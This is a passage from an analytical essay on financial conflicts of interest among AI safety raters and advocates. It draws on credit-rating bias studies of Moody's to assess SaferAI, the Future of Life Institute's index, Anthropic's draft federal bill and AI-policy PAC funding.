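A rater also decides how much proof to demand. SaferAI scores "we may consider" lower than "we will", and it checks whether a company has made a commitment, but not whether the company keeps it. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the document that normally contains them. A biased rater could accept a promise from a lab it trusts and ask another lab for evidence. Raising one criterion of average weight from 25% ("partially addressed") to 50% ("moderately addressed") adds about 0.4 points to a company's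 total, so three such generous scores among the 65 criteria would be enough to erase Anthropic's lead.

A tilt in the timing of ratings is harder to spot. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after SaferAI had finished its assessment, so the 34% rating applies to the May 2025 version. SaferAI discloses this in a footnote, and the delay looks innocent. But a rater who wanted to protect a lab could also leave an outdated rating in place by being slow to reassess the lab after bad news.

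Finally, a rater can leave out a subject on which the favored lab does badly. The most prominent rating to test for this is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies twice a year. The summer 2026 edition added subjects instead, with new indicators on major safety incidents and military use of AI, and its reviewers criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements".

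### What happened when Moody's got large shareholders

No study appears to compare AI safety raters that have a stake with raters that don't. The closest evidence comes from credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds.

Moody's, one of the two largest credit rating agencies, became a separately listed company in October 2000. From 2001 to 2010, two investment firms, Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of it, along with shares in many of the companies whose bonds it rated. *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017) found that Moody's rated the bonds of companies important to those two owners more favorably than its rivals S&P and Fitch did.

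Their working paper, *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (2015), compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, using 9,550 new bonds from 972 companies. Whatever makes a bond safe should affect both ratings, so looking at the difference between them accounts for much of what a simple comparison of companies would miss. After controls for the features of the company and the bond, Moody's ratings of the 927 bonds linked to the two owners were 0.467 notches higher relative to S&P's. (A notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A+.) The gap came from leniency at Moody's, since S&P was no tougher on these bonds than on others.

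Kedia and colleagues estimated that one extra notch from Moody's lowered a bond's yield by 0.26 percentage points, so the average tilt of half a notch saved the borrower about $400,000 a year in interest on a typical $325 million bond.

The study also looked at 398 cases in which both agencies eventually made the same downgrade. Moody's was 71 days slower than S&P for bonds issued by companies linked to Moody's owners. Upgrades showed no significant difference, but only five of the 168 involved linked companies, too few to show much.

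The tilt was larger when the owners had more at stake. It reached 0.73 notches for the tenth of linked companies in which the two firms held the largest stakes. The tilt was also larger for Berkshire's companies (0.588) than for Davis's (0.45), and Davis owned less of Moody's. Large shareholders who had held their stake for less than three years got no measurable favors.

The preprint *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls* used a different method and found a much bigger effect. It compared Berkshire's companies with a composite of similar companies without the tie and estimated that ratings were inflated by nearly two notches in 2005, after which the effect faded. This estimate is far above the others, so it is better treated as an upper limit than as the likely size.

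Moody's denied all of this. A spokesman told Alloway (2014), in *Moody's in new conflict of interest claim*, that ownership of its shares had "absolutely no bearing" on its ratings. Shivaram Rajgopal, one of the researchers, called the evidence statistical and circumstantial and said the bias could be subconscious.

### Concentrated and scattered owners

Jiang, in *Semiparametric Estimation of a Credit Rating Model*, studied a question closer to the difference between a single-lab stake and a sector-wide holding. He took 4,967 bonds from 986 issuers between 2001 and 2007 and measured how closely each issuer was tied to Moody's through all of their common shareholders. For each shareholder he multiplied two fractions, the share of Moody's that it owned (λ) and the share of its portfolio that it kept in the issuer (p), and then added up the results:

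Tie = (p₁ × λ₁) + (p₂ × λ₂) + (p₃ × λ₃) + …

A shareholder that owned 16.4% of Moody's, Berkshire's average stake, and held 5% of its portfolio in the issuer would add 0.0082. A hundred small shareholders that each owned 0.07% of Moody's and held 0.25% of their portfolios in the issuer would together add 0.000175, about 1/47 as much.

Jiang found the bias mainly in bonds linked to Moody's large shareholders, especially A-rated bonds. He found none in high-yield bonds, which are riskier, regardless of who owned the issuer. Together with the result on short-term shareholders, this suggests that a rater favors the interests of a few large, long-term owners and pays little attention to scattered ones.

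For an AI safety organization, λ could be the share of its budget that a funder supplies, and p the share of that funder's wealth in one lab. A funder who pays half the budget and has 60% of their wealth in Anthropic would add 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 to the total. If the whole budget came from people with 3% of their wealth in Anthropic through index funds, the total would be 0.03.

The formula gives a total of 0.90, the highest of the three, for a rater with a thousand small donors who all work at Anthropic and have 90% of their wealth in its shares. Yet no donor could threaten the budget alone. The Moody's evidence suggests that small owners have little influence, but Moody's small shareholders had varied interests, and these donors would all have the same one. It is unclear whether that shared interest would matter more than the small size of each donation.

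### Whether the owners simply chose better companies

Another possible explanation is that people invest in a lab because they already think it is safer. An investor and a rater might then both favor Anthropic for the same good reasons, without the shares influencing the rating. The Moody's result faces the same objection, because Berkshire is famous for picking sound companies.

One way to test for a tilt is to compare ratings before and after the rater's ownership changes, because the rated companies stay the same. Kedia and colleagues did this with companies that Berkshire or Davis had owned both before and after Moody's listed, comparing Moody's ratings with S&P's in each period. On new bonds, Moody's showed no tilt toward these companies before the listing and a clear one afterward. On existing bonds, Moody's had been the tougher of the two agencies before the listing. If the companies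 were simply better than S&P realized, Moody's should have favored them before the listing too.

Moody's higher ratings for these companies don't appear to reflect useful information from its new owners. If they did, the higher ratings should have gone with a lower estimated risk of default, and Moody's rating changes should have moved the price of insurance against default more than usual. Kedia and colleagues found neither pattern.

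Tang, Yan and Yao (2025), in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, found something similar in ESG ratings, which resemble AI safety ratings more closely. ESG ratings score companies on environmental, social and governance conduct, which is harder to define than the chance of repaying a debt. The study looked at ratings from the agency KLD and at its "sister firms", companies that shared a large shareholder with it. After a change in KLD's ownership made a company a sister firm, KLD raised that company's rating, while other agencies left theirs unchanged. The companies with inflated ratings went on to have worse ESG records.

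They also looked for innocent explanations. Shareholders might have pushed their companies to behave better, but shareholder proposals and similar efforts weren't associated with higher ratings. The researchers found modest evidence for another explanation, that companies learn through the common owner how the agency scores them and then supply favorable information that matters little. An AI lab whose staff advised a rater on its methods could benefit in the same way without anyone intending it. The researchers warn that they studied only one agency over a short period, and they don't claim to have established which explanation is correct.

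### How far the comparison holds

In these studies the rater's owners held the shares, not the rater itself, so the studies provide no direct evidence about a safety organization that has lab shares in its own endowment. Such an organization's incentive might be stronger, because it would gain without anyone having to influence it, but nobody has measured this.

The studies apply better to a rater whose funder or director owns the shares, though the pressures still differ. Former employees of Moody's told a US government inquiry that after the agency listed its shares, it rewarded compliant analysts with promotions, bonuses and stock options. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers are volunteers, mostly professors, and have little to gain from pleasing a director of the institute.

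In another respect, bias is a worse problem in AI safety ratings than in credit ratings, because events correct it slowly, if at all. Bond defaults eventually expose careless credit raters, but a lab with a poor safety record may go years without a disaster, and a careful one may be unlucky.

The effect also seems to weaken as the tie becomes less direct. S&P belonged to a larger listed company, McGraw-Hill. The 2015 working paper reported that S&P favored companies held by one of McGraw-Hill's large shareholders, but the published version reports only "some weak evidence" of this. A grantee of a foundation whose founder once bought Anthropic shares is probably in a position more like S&P's than Moody's.

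### Jaan Tallinn's ties to two raters

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, links Anthropic to the institute and, apparently, to SaferAI. The institute's page *Our people* lists him as a board member, and SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), a biography on a Singapore government site, calls him a co-founder. According to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, approached him in early 2021 while looking for investors. The headline describes Tallinn as one of Anthropic's first investors and says the company has made him a billionaire.

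His tie to SaferAI is less certain. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a blog post, says he is SaferAI's primary funder and that an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and gives input on its ratings. Both claims need confirmation from SaferAI. The post is unreliable on at least one other point. It gives the same figure, about $336 million, for Coefficient Giving's grants to AI safety research since 2017 and for its grants to all causes since 2011. The figure can't be right for both, because Coefficient also funds other causes.

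In 2023 Tallinn also sat on the board of the Center for AI Safety, whose benchmarks supply one of the nine indicators in the index's "Current Harms" domain.

None of this shows that the institute or SaferAI owns Anthropic shares, or that Tallinn has tried to influence a grade. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, reported on December 6 that he wanted a halt to AI training, which would probably cost Anthropic's shareholders a great deal. That is good evidence about his sector incentive but weaker evidence about a rating, since someone can want every lab to stop and still sincerely believe that Anthropic is the best of them.

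The test that worked for Moody's can't be run here because there are no grades from before Tallinn invested. He invested three years before SaferAI published its first ratings, and the index is only in its fourth edition. He may have backed Anthropic because he expected it to be careful, and the raters may have found that it was. He, the raters and Anthropic's founders may also share an idea of what safety requires, and a rating built on that idea would favor Anthropic even if nobody owned shares. SaferAI reduces this risk by taking its criteria from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

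A better test may be possible in 2027, when many Anthropic employees will be free to give away their shares. If some raters receive these gifts and others don't, researchers can check whether Anthropic's lead over its rivals widens only in the recipients' ratings. The July 2026 grades, from before Anthropic went public, would be a useful baseline.

### Lowering Anthropic by one grade

Until then, a reader can at least ask how large a tilt would have to be to change the result. The Summer 2026 index averaged six domain scores for each company, giving Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01 on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

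If the reviewers graded Anthropic one step too high in every domain, such as giving a B where it deserved a B-minus, its overall score should be lower. Each step is worth 0.3 or 0.4 points. Lowering all six of Anthropic's published letter grades by one step would reduce its score by an average of 0.33, to 2.33. Anthropic would still be first, but only by 0.05.

This test covers only half of the relative incentive, because the same rater might also have lowered OpenAI's grade. The table adds that case and uses the published letter grades throughout.

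| Assumed error in every domain | Anthropic, corrected | OpenAI, corrected | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.66 | 2.28 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic half a step too high | 2.49 | 2.28 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic one step too high | 2.33 | 2.28 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic half a step too high, OpenAI half a step too low | 2.49 | 2.46 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic one step too high, OpenAI one step too low | 2.33 | 2.63 | OpenAI |
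| Anthropic two steps too high | 2.01 | 2.28 | OpenAI |

Anthropic's lead is therefore a little more than one grade step. The average tilt at Moody's was about half a notch, and even the companies most important to its owners gained less than one. Credit notches and index grades are different units, but if we roughly equate them, a tilt of the usual size at Moody's would not have changed who came first, while one as large as the preprint's two notches would have.

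Anthropic's lead is less secure in the individual domains. It leads in five of the six, but if its grade in each were one step lower, it would have the best letter grade in only three: current harms, governance and information sharing.

The overall letter grades are even more sensitive to small differences in grading. The index rounds down, so a score of 0.65 earns an F even though a D-minus begins at 0.7. OpenAI fell from a C-plus to a C in this edition because its score was 0.02 points below the 2.3 needed for a C-plus. If five reviewers graded each domain, one reviewer could have prevented the downgrade by marking OpenAI one step higher in two domains. For a reader worried about bias, the scores are a better guide than small changes in the letters.

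The Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic 2.64 and OpenAI 2.10, and the winter edition put Anthropic first in every domain. By July 2026, Anthropic's lead had shrunk from 0.54 to 0.38, and OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic on risk assessment. If the tilt grew with the value of the stake, as it did at Moody's, the lead should have widened as Anthropic became more valuable. The narrower lead is weak evidence against a tilt, because the companies' practices and the index's indicators also changed over that year.

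### What an outside panel can and cannot fix

The institute recruited seven outside experts to grade the companies, choosing them partly because they had no conflicts of interest, and averaged their grades. Averaging protects strongly against one biased reviewer. Each domain had five reviewers, so to create Anthropic's lead over OpenAI alone, one reviewer would have had to overrate Anthropic by 1.9 points, roughly the difference between a C and an A, in all six domains.

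Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the reviewers share. The institute's staff choose the companies and indicators and assemble the evidence, and every reviewer works from the same grading sheets. If those sheets were slanted toward one lab, all seven experts would grade it too generously, even if they were honest. The institute tries to prevent this by applying the same search rules to every company, and it publishes the sheets so that outsiders can check them for slant or regrade the companies.

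Outsiders can't check the grades in the same way. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, which probably helps reviewers be candid but hides whether they agreed. A 2.7 could mean everyone chose a B-minus, or some gave an A and others a D. The reviewers also decide how much each indicator matters within a domain, so nobody can test the weights as they can with SaferAI's tables. Publishing the grades without names would solve most of this, though with only seven reviewers, some readers might guess who gave which grade.

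SaferAI's rating is not independent of the index either. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence SaferAI supplied for its "Safety Frameworks" domain, although the institute's own reviewers do the scoring. The overlap goes back at least a year, as the institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) sheet has criteria that closely resemble SaferAI's and gives risk identification the same 25% weight. Someone who cites both ratings as separate proof that Anthropic leads is counting part of the evidence twice.

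The overlap doesn't explain Anthropic's place in the index, though. Going by the published letter grades, Anthropic would score 2.65 and OpenAI 2.28 without the shared domain, almost exactly their current scores. An error in SaferAI's material could mislead readers about the companies' frameworks without changing the overall order.

### SaferAI's downgrades of Anthropic

SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score more than once. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* counts three downgrades but gives figures for only two, from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7. The last figure matches the 34% in SaferAI's paper. When Anthropic rewrote its framework in 2024, SaferAI objected publicly that the company had replaced precise thresholds with vaguer descriptions.

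This counts against the idea that SaferAI protects Anthropic. A rater that favored its alleged main funder's investment would not keep publishing bad news about it. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because SaferAI changed its method between the ratings. It stopped giving credit for material outside the frameworks, so some of the fall may reflect the new rules. A rater can also downgrade a company and still favor it. Moody's downgraded its owners' companies, but it took longer to do so. A more useful test would compare how fast and how far SaferAI cut Anthropic's score with how it cut other companies' scores for similar retreats.

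SaferAI has another conflict of interest, unrelated to shares. It helped G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, write its safety framework, and then ranked that framework third of the twelve, with a score of 24%. SaferAI discloses this in its paper. It also publishes its reasoning for all 780 scores, so a skeptic can read what G42 got credit for and check whether similar wording earned other companies the same credit.

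### Harshness as a way to prove independence

A rater with a known tie to a lab may also grade it too harshly, because a severe grade is an easy way to look independent. Readers who then discount the rating for suspected favoritism are marking down a score that was already too low.

There is little direct evidence of this among raters. Jiang speculates that Moody's did not favor high-yield bonds because they default more often and a default would have damaged its reputation. That would be restraint, not harshness. The later analysis of FDA panels is closer to evidence of harshness, since under its broader definition of a conflict, conflicted members were less likely to vote for approval.

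The grade-step test can also check for harshness toward Anthropic. If the reviewers had marked Anthropic one step too low in every domain, its corrected score would be 3.01, a B instead of a C-plus. It would still rank first, but the harsh marking could have made the whole industry look worse than it is and OpenAI look closer to the leader.

A good way to look for either bias is to compare how the rater treats labs that share a fault. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Its summary of recommendations includes reversing this for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but lists other steps for OpenAI and Meta. The reviewers may have thought those two had more urgent problems. Even so, the summary is harder on Anthropic than on OpenAI and Meta on this point,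 which is the opposite of what a reader worried about Tallinn's shares would expect.

### A checklist for readers

- Find out who funds, governs and advises the rater, and which labs those people own shares in or work for.
- Look at which indicators the rater has added or dropped since the last edition, and which lab gained from the change.
- Change the weights, or leave out one domain, and see whether the order stays the same.
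- Lower the lab you suspect the rater of favoring by one grade step in every domain. Then raise its closest rival by one step as well.
- Choose a fault that several labs share and compare the grades and the wording that each received for it.
- Compare how long the rater took to lower each lab's score after that lab weakened a policy.
- Before treating a second rating as confirmation, check whether it uses the same indicators, evidence or funder.

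## Judging advocacy for laws that cost some developers more than others

A law can move business between labs directly, by raising one company's costs more than another's, while a safety rating does so only if customers or investors act on it. In the $60 million example, the uneven rule still left the owner of lab A a little poorer. Some rules would leave that owner richer than if the government had done nothing, giving an organization with a stake in A a financial reason to campaign for regulation.

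### How a company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the theory in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Picture a large company that competes with many smaller ones, and a rule that adds more to the smaller companies' costs than to its own. The smaller companies now supply less at any given price, so some of their customers turn to the large one, which can sell as much as before at a higher price. Its own costs have gone up too. It gains overall if:

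Rise in price > rise in its own cost per unit

The rise in price here means the increase it could charge while still selling its original quantity. In a simple version of the model, that increase is:

Rise in price = t × (s × e) ÷ (s × e + d)

The rule costs the rivals t per unit, and s is their share of the market. Rivals cut supply by e% when the price they keep after costs falls by 1%, and customers cut their purchases by d% when the price rises by 1%.

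Suppose the rivals have 20% of the market, e is 5 and d is 1.5. A rule that costs them $1 per unit raises the price by 40 cents. If the same rule costs the large company only 20 cents per unit, the company gains 20 cents on each unit it sells. If the rule costs every company $1 per unit, the large company loses 60 cents per unit. In this model, the large company can't gain from a rule that costs every company the same amount per unit, because the price always rises by less than the added cost.

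Someone who owns the same fraction of every lab gains less from the unequal rule than someone who owns that fraction of the large company alone. Out of every 100 units, the large company sells 80 and gains $16, while its rivals sell 20 and lose 60 cents on each, or $12. A 1% stake in the large company therefore gains 16 cents, while a 1% stake in every lab gains 4 cents. A sector-wide holding does even worse, because it also includes chipmakers and cloud providers, which lose orders when the smaller labs cut back.

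### Fixed costs and costs that grow with size

Some safety rules, such as requirements for a security program or an outside evaluation of each new model, cost a lab about the same however much it sells. A cost of $200 million a year is about 0.3% of revenue for a lab that takes in $68 billion and 20% for one that takes in $1 billion. The table compares this with other ways to write the rule. All the figures are illustrative.

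| Rule | Lab earning $68 billion | Lab earning $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of $200 million | $200 million (0.3%) | $200 million (20%) |
| Fee of 0.3% of revenue | $204 million (0.3%) | $3 million (0.3%) |
| Testing cost that grows with model size; the small lab's model is a twentieth as large | $200 million (0.3%) | $10 million (1%) |
| Fixed cost, but only for labs earning over $10 billion | $200 million (0.3%) | $0 |

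A cost tied to model size can still be hard on small companies. A young lab with little revenue may train a model almost as large as the leader's, and the third rule would then affect that lab much as the first would.

A rule whose fixed cost equals 0.3% of the large lab's revenue and 20% of the small lab's doesn't necessarily benefit the large lab. A fixed cost doesn't change the expense of serving one more customer, so it doesn't raise prices by itself. The large lab is $200 million poorer unless the rule makes some rivals close, shrink or never start. If it keeps 50 cents of every extra dollar of sales, it needs $400 million in new sales to break even. If only the small lab closed, the large lab would have to win 40% of the small lab's sales. If five labs of that size closed, it would need only 8% of their combined sales. An accusation that a lab backs a costly rule for profit is therefore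 hard to judge without estimating how many competitors the rule would push out.

If all five do close and the large lab picks up a fifth of their $5 billion in sales, it earns an extra $500 million a year. After paying the $200 million, it is $300 million ahead. If each of the five had been making $150 million a year in profit before the rule, their owners lose a total of $750 million a year. Someone with 1% of the large lab gains $3 million a year, while someone with 1% of all six loses $4.5 million.

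The last rule in the table instead favors the small lab, which pays nothing and may win customers from the large one. The owner of all the labs again takes both the gain and the loss, so the net effect is smaller than for someone who owns only the small lab.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Critics have accused the company of self-interest, some because they say it wants strict rules that would hold back competitors, and others because they say its draft is too weak.

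The main bill already before Congress was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Both that bill and Anthropic's draft would require outside evaluators to examine labs for catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act includes standards and licenses for those evaluators, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, pointed out that Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would let the lab pay its evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the result, and would give them 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a group that works on AI law, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding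 audit at the lowest price.

The draft would also make it hard for the government to block a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and that it involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Only risks from bioweapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control would count. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

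Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that a dangerous model would probably be harder to stop than under existing law. The draft gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators later, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. But Hashim found parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including its provisions on labs' security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

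A wish to raise rivals' costs explains very little of this advocacy. Lenient evaluations and a high bar for blocking models make regulation cheaper for every developer. Replacing several state laws with one federal law removes a fixed cost that is hardest for small labs to bear. An investor with a stake in the whole sector would like these provisions about as much as Anthropic's shareholders would.

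The court test may be an exception. It covers every lab equally on paper, but a lab that expects the government to target it next gains more from a court's protection than its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, cites the government's treatment of Anthropic's model Fable 5 as an example of officials acting first and arguing later. Hashim likewise saw the draft bill as the work of a company that the executive branch had targeted.

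Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's published policy framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company hoped to see in law. He said the damage and injury thresholds came from California law. He promised to rewrite the section on state laws so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He defended a meaningful court test for blocking as a guard against abuse, but agreed that the test shouldn't be so strict that the government could never use the power.

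Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on December 7. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said his team had exceeded the intended scope of the work. He also said he had never read the text, and wrote that he would have read every word twice if it had been a serious attempt to pass a bill. That makes the draft weaker evidence of what Anthropic's leaders want, but it may still be decent evidence of what a lab's policy staff write when nobody at the top is checking for a conflict.

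Some of Anthropic's other positions fit the theory better. In the same post, which 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认"幕后推动"AI法案* (2026) describes, Amodei said the company had promoted bills stronger than California's in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and had played a key role in passing the Illinois law. Such laws bind Anthropic too, but a large company can bear a fixed cost more easily than a small one. Some users responding to the post accused him of wanting strict rules to suppress open-source models, which anyone can download and which threaten Anthropic's sales. The incentive they describe is plausible, since a developer that gives its model away has less revenue to pay for compliance, but they offered no evidence that it was his motive. A state law may also fail to reach foreign developers, which would put Anthropic at a disadvantage against them.

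Export controls show the difference between the two kinds of holding more clearly. In July, Anthropic (2026) called for tighter controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and for action against distillation attacks, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. These measures would raise costs for Anthropic's foreign competitors, and the chip controls would also reduce American chipmakers' sales. A safety organization with only Anthropic shares would have a financial reason to support the measures, while one with a sector-wide holding would have to weigh the labs' gains against the chipmakers' losses.

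### Who pays for the two campaigns

The dispute over AI laws has also become a contest between two political networks. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state rules. Public First Action, a nonprofit, supports AI safeguards and has affiliated super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Using federal records, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores of New York, who campaigned for AI regulation and lost.

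Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the first gift as support for candidates, but Anthropic says that neither gift may go toward influencing an election. Even so, the gifts can help campaigns indirectly, because Anthropic's money can pay for policy work and free other donors' money for campaigns.

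Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by June 30, with only the first $20 million coming from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's July gift brought the total above $100 million and its own share to less than 40%. Most of the other donors are anonymous. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million that the nonprofit passed to its super PACs came from undisclosed donors other than Anthropic. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First Action, has said that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X have also given, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

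Leading the Future's super PACs must name their donors. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which draws on federal filings, puts the network's total at $80.8 million. That total appears to count $5 million twice, because NOTUS reported that the lead committee transferred that amount to Think Big, its affiliate for Democratic races. Excluding the transfer, the named donors gave about $75.9 million. The table groups them and Public First's known backers by where their interest in AI lies.

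| Backer | Amount | Network | Interest in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $50 million | Leading the Future | Many companies, through their venture capital firm |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman | $25 million | Leading the Future | Mainly one lab |
| Ron Conway | $500,000 | Leading the Future | Many startups, through his firm SV Angel |
| Lonsdale Enterprises | $250,000 | Leading the Future | Unclear; Joe Lonsdale co-founded the software company Palantir |
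| Perplexity | $100,000 | Leading the Future | Its own AI business, which is not a frontier lab |
| Anthropic | $40 million | Public First | One lab |
| Dario Amodei and other Anthropic employees | About $3.2 million | Public First | Mainly one lab |

Two thirds of Leading the Future's disclosed money therefore came from investors in many AI companies, and one third from a couple whose main interest is in OpenAI. The investors in many companies aren't perfectly neutral between labs. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calls Andreessen Horowitz a major investor in AI, but the firm's stakes are unlikely to be spread across AI companies in proportion to their size. Sledge also counts OpenAI's investors among the network's backers.

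The filings don't account for all the money the network has announced. In April it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026). Some of the $64 million not in the filings may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors, and some may have been pledged but not given. Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would give $50 million, but they never gave the second half, and Brockman told OpenAI's staff in June that he had no plans to give more (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

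The investors behave as the sector incentive predicts, funding a campaign against rules that could lower the value of many AI companies at once. The single-lab holders are harder to explain, because the Brockmans funded the same campaign while Anthropic and its employees funded the opposing one. The relative and sector incentives of a single-lab stake conflict here, and the size of the stake doesn't determine which one the holder follows. Knowing that a group's donors hold a stake in a single lab is therefore not enough to predict what the group will lobby for.

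### Provisions that separate a lab's interest from safety

A more reliable test is to find provisions where the lab's financial interest conflicts with the organization's stated mission and see which one the organization followed. Where the two agree, the organization's position is not evidence for or against a conflict of interest. The table applies this test to an organization with a stake in Anthropic whose mission is to reduce catastrophic risk.

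| Provision | Anthropic's financial interest | The mission | Useful for the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety test results | Mild support, since it already publishes many | Support | No |
| Export controls on chips | Support | Usually support | No |
| Licensing of evaluators | Mixed: costs Anthropic money, but small rivals proportionally more | Support | Somewhat |
| A fast way to block a dangerous model | Oppose | Support | Yes |
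| Freedom for states to pass stronger laws | Oppose | Support, unless the federal law is very strong | Yes |

Anthropic's record on the fourth provision is poor. In July it said that governments should ultimately have a way to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Its October draft gave the government that power but made it very hard to use. Mowshowitz concluded that the company seemed to be putting its business interests first.

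Encode's Nathan Calvin sided with the mission on blocking models, and LawAI's Charlie Bullock did so on licensing evaluators. How much credit they deserve depends partly on their organizations' funding, because an organization that expects no money from Anthropic's employees or founders would have had little to lose by objecting.

Public First Action would be a better subject, because it has already accepted $40 million from Anthropic. Reuters reported in February that the group opposes federal efforts to override state AI laws, and Anthropic's draft would have overridden several of them. If the group objected publicly, that would be strong evidence of its independence. Silence would be weaker evidence that it lacks independence, since lobbyists often prefer to object in private, but it would count for more if the group had publicly attacked a similar clause in someone else's bill.

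Anyone applying the test should write down what each interest implies before looking at the organization's position. Otherwise they can easily invent a commercial motive for whatever the organization did. For example, they could read support for strict evaluations as an attempt to burden small labs, or opposition to strict evaluations as an attempt to protect Anthropic. It also helps to check whether the organization took its position before it received the money.

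### Safety researchers who turned on Anthropic

Ties to Anthropic do not reliably make people loyal to it, since many of its critics come from the community that supplied most of its early staff. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described a public break between the company and some prominent figures in AI safety in the months before its listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organization that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, said that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He added that many researchers he knew considered it the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones without human involvement. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left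 Anthropic in September over safety concerns, spoke to the crowd.

Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its aim of making safety something on which AI companies compete.

It isn't clear whether Adler or Coxon owns shares in any lab, and the answer would change what their criticism shows. If Coxon kept Anthropic stock from his time there, he was campaigning for a ban that could cost him a lot of money. If he has none, his protest shows only that a person without a stake can criticize the company. If Adler still holds OpenAI shares from his old job, criticism of Anthropic would be in line with his financial interest, even if it were sincere.

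Some of OpenAI's own staff announced in July that they would together give over $200,000 to a super PAC called the Guardrails Alliance. It opposes the super PAC that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had funded. OpenAI gives many employees equity, so some of these donors were probably paying to promote rules that could reduce their own wealth. The sum is less than 1% of what the Brockmans gave.

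These cases show that loyalty isn't automatic, but they don't show how common silence is, because a researcher who decides not to criticize a possible funder leaves no record. The people who speak up may also be those who have already given up on working at a lab or receiving its money.

### When a lab and a safety group agree

A lab and a safety group may support the same law because it is a good law, and this is the best reply to the suspicion that the group's stake explains its support. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. As with ratings, sharing the founders' view of the risks could explain both an organization's stake in Anthropic and its position on a law.

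A law can be good even if it hurts a developer's rivals. The danger from a model depends on its capabilities, not its developer's revenue, so a lab that earns $1 billion may need the same $200 million in safeguards as one that earns $68 billion. Exempting the smaller lab would protect competition but could leave the public exposed to danger from its model.

Readers who can judge the law on its merits should do so first, and then they hardly need to know who owns what. The stake matters more on questions that outsiders can't easily check, such as how strict an evaluation must be or where to set a threshold. On those, a reader can ask whether another version of the rule would protect the public equally well at less cost to small developers. For instance, a government could pay for evaluations with a fee on revenue and keep the same tests for everyone. If an organization with a stake in a single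 lab backs this version, it gives up the advantage that a fixed evaluation cost would have given that lab. If it insists on the fixed cost, it should be able to explain what extra safety the public gets in return.

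## Judging positions on sector-wide regulation and pauses

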